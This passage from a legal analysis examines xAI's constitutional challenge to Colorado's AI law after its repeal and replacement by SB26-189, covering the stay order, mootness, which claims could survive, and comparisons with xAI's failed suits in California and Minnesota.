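The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its copy of the docket on November 16. By then, Weiser had not filed an answer, xAI had not moved for an injunction, and no judge had ruled on the merits. The only activity after the April 27 order was on October 2, when a lawyer moved to withdraw and the court ruled on the request. The docket does not identify the lawyer or the client, so we cannot infer anyone's plans from the withdrawal.

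The parties agreed to this inactivity when they asked for the stay. In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) still described enforcement as suspended in October.

### What comes next

xAI will almost certainly have to amend its complaint, which challenges only SB24-205. In *Little v. Jones* (2010), the Tenth Circuit held that a party seeking a preliminary injunction must connect the harm it fears to the conduct alleged in its complaint. A motion against SB26-189 would fail that test if xAI kept its old complaint. Amending should be easy, because Rule 15 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives a plaintiff one amendment without permission until 21 days after the defendant responds, and Weiser has not responded.

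xAI would file its injunction motion with the amended complaint or soon after it. The court's local rules normally give the other side 21 days to respond to a motion and the moving party 14 days to reply. But paragraph 3 of Chung's order stays "all case management and other deadlines" until the court resolves xAI's motion. Read literally, that includes the deadline for responding to the motion, so a judge would have to set a separate schedule.

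If Domenico rules against xAI, the company could appeal and use the last 14 days of the protected period to ask him, and then the Tenth Circuit, to block enforcement during the appeal.

Weiser has agreed to pause a lawsuit against him before. The drug maker Amneal sued him in the same court over a requirement that manufacturers reimburse or resupply pharmacies. According to Amneal Pharmaceuticals' *Joint Motion to Reopen* (2025), the two sides had asked for a stay until the Tenth Circuit decided an appeal in a similar case brought by Teva, another drug maker. They later jointly asked the court to reopen the case. xAI has more control than Amneal, which could not control when its stay ended, because xAI's stay lasts until a judge rules on a motion that xAI must file.

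### What if xAI never files?

The order has no fixed end date. Paragraph 1 protects conduct up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's motion, so if xAI never filed the motion, the protected period would never end. xAI would be violating the filing deadline in paragraph 2, but Chung set no penalty for missing it.

The attorney general would then have to ask the court for help. Under Rule 54(b), a judge can revise an interim order before final judgment, so Domenico could lift the bar on enforcement or give it an end date. He could also dismiss the case under Rule 41(b), which covers plaintiffs who stop pursuing a lawsuit or disobey a court order. The Tenth Circuit treats dismissal as a last resort. In *Ehrenhaus v. Reynolds* (1992), it told judges to consider, among other things, whether they had warned the plaintiff and whether a lighter penalty would work. Domenico would probably start by setting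 a final deadline.

xAI could also drop the case. Because Weiser has neither answered nor moved for summary judgment, Rule 41(a) lets xAI dismiss its claims by filing a notice, without anyone's permission. Interim orders normally lapse when a case ends. The attorney general could then argue that she was free to pursue violations from the protected period. A lender that had sent no notices since January would have to rely on Weiser's stipulation, or on the unfairness of punishing conduct that a court order had covered. xAI would not have to warn the lender first.

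The United States could keep its own claim pending without xAI, at least for a while, because the order sets no deadline for the federal government. But the bar on enforcement depends on xAI's motion, so it might not last if only the United States remained in the case.

### Did the repeal make the case moot?

Federal courts decide only live disputes, and a case becomes moot when a ruling would no longer make a practical difference. Repealing a law usually makes a request to block it moot. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. City of New York* (2020), gun owners challenged a city rule on where they could take their handguns. The city changed the rule while the case was before the Supreme Court, and the Court held that the request for an injunction was moot because the owners had received what they asked for.

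But a legislature cannot always end a lawsuit by replacing the challenged law. In *Northeastern Florida Chapter of the Associated General Contractors v. Jacksonville* (1993), contractors challenged an ordinance that set aside a tenth of the city's contract spending for businesses owned by minorities and women. The city replaced it with a narrower program of preferences. The Supreme Court let the case continue because the new ordinance disadvantaged the contractors "in the same fundamental way." Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented because she thought the two ordinances differed too much.

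The Tenth Circuit adopted the majority's approach in *Citizens for Responsible Government v. Davidson* (2000), a challenge to Colorado's campaign finance law. It explained that a dispute survives if the new statute is similar enough that the challenged conduct can be said to continue. In *Camfield v. Oklahoma City* a year later, police had taken a man's videotape of *The Tin Drum*. The court held that he could no longer challenge the state's child pornography statute because legislators had since amended it.

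Under these decisions, the repeal probably makes part of xAI's case moot. SB26-189 doesn't include a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so a ruling on that duty would address a requirement that no longer exists. The new law still requires developers to disclose information about their systems, so a smaller version of the dispute over compelled speech remains.

This would not require xAI to file a new lawsuit. In *Diffenderfer v. Central Baptist Church* (1972), the Supreme Court sent a challenge to a repealed Florida tax exemption back to the trial court so that the plaintiffs could amend their complaint to challenge the law that replaced it. Paragraph 2 gives xAI the same opportunity.

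On a literal reading of SB26-189, the old law took effect on June 30 and remains in force until January 1. If so, xAI's original claims would still be live in December, and they might survive the repeal if the state could later seek penalties for what xAI did in the second half of 2026.

An attorney general could remove that threat by promising never to seek those penalties. In *Brown v. Buhman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit dismissed a challenge to Utah's bigamy law by the family from the television show *Sister Wives*, after the county prosecutor closed their case and adopted a policy against such prosecutions. Weiser did not make such a lasting promise in his stipulation, because it is part of a temporary arrangement based on the assumption that xAI will continue to sue.

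### Which of xAI's claims could survive?

xAI's first claim, that the law would force it to change what Grok tells people, loses most of its basis. It relied on the duty of reasonable care, the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exception, and none of these appears in the new law.

xAI might try to restate the claim against section 6-1-1707, which confirms that developers can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws when their systems influence a decision. It could argue that the threat of liability still pressures it to alter Grok's answers. But in its complaint, xAI named the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act as one of the less restrictive alternatives to SB24-205, so it would now be objecting to the kind of law it had recommended. It might also be suing the wrong official. The attorney general's exclusive power covers sections 6-1-1702 to 6-1-1705,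 while section 6-1-1707 concerns discrimination suits that other people can bring.

The second claim, about compelled disclosure, has the best chance of surviving. The Colorado General Assembly still requires developers to give business customers a general statement of a system's intended uses and a description of its categories of training data and its known limitations and risks. Developers must also explain how to monitor the system and have people review its output. These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for use in consequential decisions.

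xAI could reuse several of its arguments against these duties. It cites *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), a decision by the federal court in Colorado, in arguing that strict scrutiny applies when a state makes companies disclose their products' risks. Its argument against applying *Zauderer* would also cover technical documents for customers, since they are not advertising. xAI also says that Colorado could test AI models and publish the results itself.

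The new duties are easier for Colorado to defend, though. Developers no longer have to explain how they tested for discrimination, publish how they handle it or report it to the state. xAI had argued that these disclosures would force it to take a side on what counts as discrimination. A list of training data categories is much closer to plain fact. The law also protects trade secrets, and only customers receive the documents.

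xAI's third claim concerns the law's reach outside Colorado. Its example of a Colorado resident visiting an out-of-state clinic is now much weaker. xAI would no longer owe that patient a duty of care. It would have to provide documents to the clinic's owner, and only if the owner did business in Colorado. But the law still protects Colorado residents and doesn't require them to be in the state, so xAI could keep a version of the argument.

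The health care exemption may give someone a better Commerce Clause claim. SB26-189 exempts most decisions by health care providers, but only if the providers operate from a location in Colorado. A telehealth company in Utah that treats Coloradans would therefore have duties that a clinic in Denver does not. Courts are far more suspicious of laws that favor in-state businesses than of laws that burden everyone alike. The Utah company would be a more natural plaintiff than xAI, which would have to show that the difference harmed its business.

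The fourth claim, under *Pike*, is now weak. xAI's main burden was the cost of retraining or altering Grok for the whole country, and the new law does not require either. Writing documentation and keeping records for three years also costs money, but xAI would struggle to show that the cost clearly exceeds the benefit of telling employers and lenders about a system's limitations.

The fifth claim, vagueness, could survive in part. xAI's questions about "historical discrimination" and "credible" reports no longer matter. But SB26-189 still asks developers to describe "known harmful or inappropriate uses," a phrase xAI had attacked, and the same official still writes and enforces the rules. Those rules may weaken the claim before xAI can file it. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court told federal courts to consider how an enforcement agency interprets a law when someone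 challenges the whole law as too vague. Final rules on when a system "materially influences" a decision would be such an interpretation.

The sixth claim, equal protection, is the hardest to restate against the new law. It depended on the old law's diversity exception and its duty to avoid unequal results. The new law does not treat developers differently according to which groups their systems favor.

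Even if xAI won on every claim it could restate, most of SB26-189 would probably remain. Because xAI sued only as a developer, it has no obvious way to challenge the notices, explanations and human review that banks, landlords and employers must provide.

### The federal government's claim

Repeal affects the United States more than xAI, because the Justice Department made only an equal protection claim. On January 1, the repeal removes both provisions the department objected to, the duty to prevent unintended disparities and the diversity exception. Once the stay ends, Colorado's attorney general could ask Domenico to dismiss the department's complaint as moot, unless the old law still has some effect.

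If xAI dropped its equal protection claim, the United States might lose its basis for staying in the case, because its right to intervene depended on that claim. But Section 902 of Title IX of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles the government, once it has joined, to "the same relief as if it had instituted the action."

The Supreme Court read that wording broadly in *Pasadena City Board of Education v. Spangler* (1976), a school desegregation case. The students who had sued had all graduated, which would normally have ended the dispute, but the Court held that the United States could continue the case without them. The desegregation order was still in force, so there was still a dispute to resolve. The Colorado case would differ because the challenged provisions would be gone, even though the plaintiff would remain.

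The federal government could try another route, such as asking permission to join xAI's remaining claims under Rule 24(b). It would then argue about disclosure or interstate commerce, a large change from its April complaint.

### What xAI would have to prove

To get a preliminary injunction, xAI would have to meet the test the Supreme Court set out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). It would have to show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Courts usually consider the last two together when the government is the opponent. In *Diné Citizens v. Jewell* (2016), the Tenth Circuit rejected a more relaxed test that let a party make up for weaker legal arguments by showing that the other factors strongly favored it.

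Harm is irreparable if money awarded later could not make up for it. A plurality of the Supreme Court wrote in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that losing First Amendment freedoms, even briefly, is irreparable harm. If its speech claim was strong, xAI would therefore have a good argument that its harm was irreparable, but it would still need to show that the harm was likely and imminent.

Colorado can respond by pointing to the agreed bar on enforcement. When xAI files, Attorney General Weiser will be under a court order not to pursue the company, so it can withhold the documents without risking a penalty. The complaint makes this response harder for xAI to answer, because xAI based the threat of enforcement partly on the fact that Weiser "has not disclaimed any intent" to enforce the law, and he temporarily disclaimed it 15 days later. In *Peck v. McCann* (2022), the Tenth Circuit listed a state's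 promise not to enforce a law among the factors that bear on whether a plaintiff faces a credible threat of enforcement.

This response should not succeed, because the protection would end two weeks after a ruling, even if Domenico denied the injunction because xAI was safe from enforcement. It is more sensible to assess the harm xAI would face once the protection ends. On that view, the stay postpones the harm and barely weakens xAI's case for an injunction.

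Colorado has better arguments about what would happen afterward. Until 2030, xAI would usually have 60 days to fix a violation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the act. It could therefore avoid a lawsuit by producing the missing documents after it received a notice. xAI would reply that its complaint is about being forced to produce them at all, which the 60-day period would not prevent.

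The attorney general could also argue that xAI can avoid the law by contract. If xAI stopped marketing Grok for consequential decisions and banned such use in its business terms, as it already does in its consumer terms, many of its duties under the law would no longer apply. But xAI would lose business. It told the court that it was signing up customers who would use Grok for decisions about lending, insurance and housing.

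A new promise from the attorney general not to enforce the law against xAI until the whole lawsuit ended could matter more than any of these arguments. xAI would then have little need for a preliminary injunction, and Domenico could deny the motion without leaving the company exposed to enforcement.

### xAI's defeats in California and Minnesota

xAI asked federal courts in two other states to block AI laws in 2026 and lost both times, for different reasons.

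| | California | Minnesota | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AB 2013, on disclosing AI training data | HF 1606, a ban on "nudification" technology | SB24-205, replaced by SB26-189 |
| When xAI sued | December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect | July 27, 2026, five days before | April 9, 2026, 82 days before SB24-205's start date |
| Preliminary injunction | Denied March 5, 2026 | Denied September 4, 2026 | No motion on the docket by November 16 |
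| Main reason | xAI had not shown it was likely to win | Delay and no irreparable harm | None yet |
| Appeal | Pending in the Ninth Circuit as of summer 2026 | xAI filed notice on September 4 | None |

The California case is the closer guide to xAI's legal arguments, because AB 2013 also requires developers to describe their training data. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) places the lawsuit in the Central District of California. The judge criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025) adds that xAI had not shown that the law would affect its trade secrets.

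In Colorado, xAI would need to be more specific about which documents it would have to write and how writing them would burden its speech. A trade-secret argument would be harder to make there, since SB26-189 lets developers protect their trade secrets.

The Ninth Circuit may decide the California appeal first. In July the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief supporting California's law. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed First Amendment standard to laws that require accurate information about commercial products. Such a ruling would not bind Domenico, whose court is in the Tenth Circuit, but it would hurt xAI's best remaining claim. If xAI won the appeal, it would have a useful precedent against a law that requires similar information.

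In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on tools that create realistic images of a person's intimate parts, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI asked for emergency relief on July 29, and Judge Donovan Frank refused two days later. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) quotes him as writing that xAI had filed "nearly three months after the law was signed" and that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate."

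Techdirt found this reasoning a bit odd, because last-minute challenges to state laws are fairly common and a single use of Grok could have cost xAI a huge sum. The criticism is reasonable, since a company's delay does not reduce a $500,000 penalty. But the judge could fairly ask why a company facing that much liability had let most of the available time pass.

The judge denied a preliminary injunction in September, after a hearing. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that he again relied mainly on xAI's lack of diligence, found no irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favored the state.

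Without the April 27 order, xAI would have the same problem with delay in Colorado as in Minnesota. Polis signed SB26-189 on May 14, and a motion in January would come eight months later, far longer than the delay in Minnesota. But a federal judge set xAI's filing date, and the attorney general had agreed to it, so xAI has a very strong excuse for waiting. The Tenth Circuit also treated delay as only one factor in judging irreparable harm in *Fish v. Kobach* (2016).

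This excuse holds only until the deadline. If xAI files late, the attorney general could cite the Minnesota decisions and add that xAI had ignored a court order. Asking for more time would probably also raise questions, because it suggests that xAI does not urgently need protection.

The stay may also help xAI on the balance of hardships. States usually argue that blocking one of their laws harms the public. Colorado's attorney general accepted a pause lasting many months, which makes it harder to claim that a few more months would be intolerable. The state could reply that he agreed to the pause when legislators were about to rewrite the law, and that residents have a stronger interest in enforcing the version that finally passed. The stay does not help xAI on the merits, which is where it lost in California.

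### A new attorney general

Jena Griswold won the November election to succeed Weiser and is due to take office on January 12, 2027. Under Rule 25(d), she will then automatically replace him as the defendant, so xAI will not have to sue her separately. The case can continue even if nobody asks the court to change its name, which should become *X.AI LLC v. Griswold*.

The April 27 order will also bind Weiser's successor, because xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity. In *Kentucky v. Graham* (1985), the Supreme Court explained that when an official sued in that capacity leaves office, the successor takes over the official's role in the lawsuit.

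A change of officeholder can undermine a plaintiff's case. In *Spomer v. Littleton* (1974), Black residents of Cairo, Illinois, accused a local prosecutor of racial discrimination. After a new prosecutor replaced him, the Supreme Court sent the case back because the residents had never alleged that the new one would behave the same way. xAI is in an easier position because it objects to the law itself, which the attorney general "shall enforce" under SB26-189.

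Griswold could still change the state's strategy. She could ask Domenico to lift the bar under Rule 54(b), arguing that the parties wanted to give legislators time to act and that legislators did so in May. She would have a reasonable case, although xAI would point out that the parties also chose to wait for final rules. She could instead leave the order in place and oppose the injunction, or offer xAI a longer promise of non-enforcement.

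She may have to decide quickly. If Weiser adopted the rules on December 15, xAI's motion would be due on the day she takes office, and her lawyers would write the state's first response to xAI's constitutional claims.
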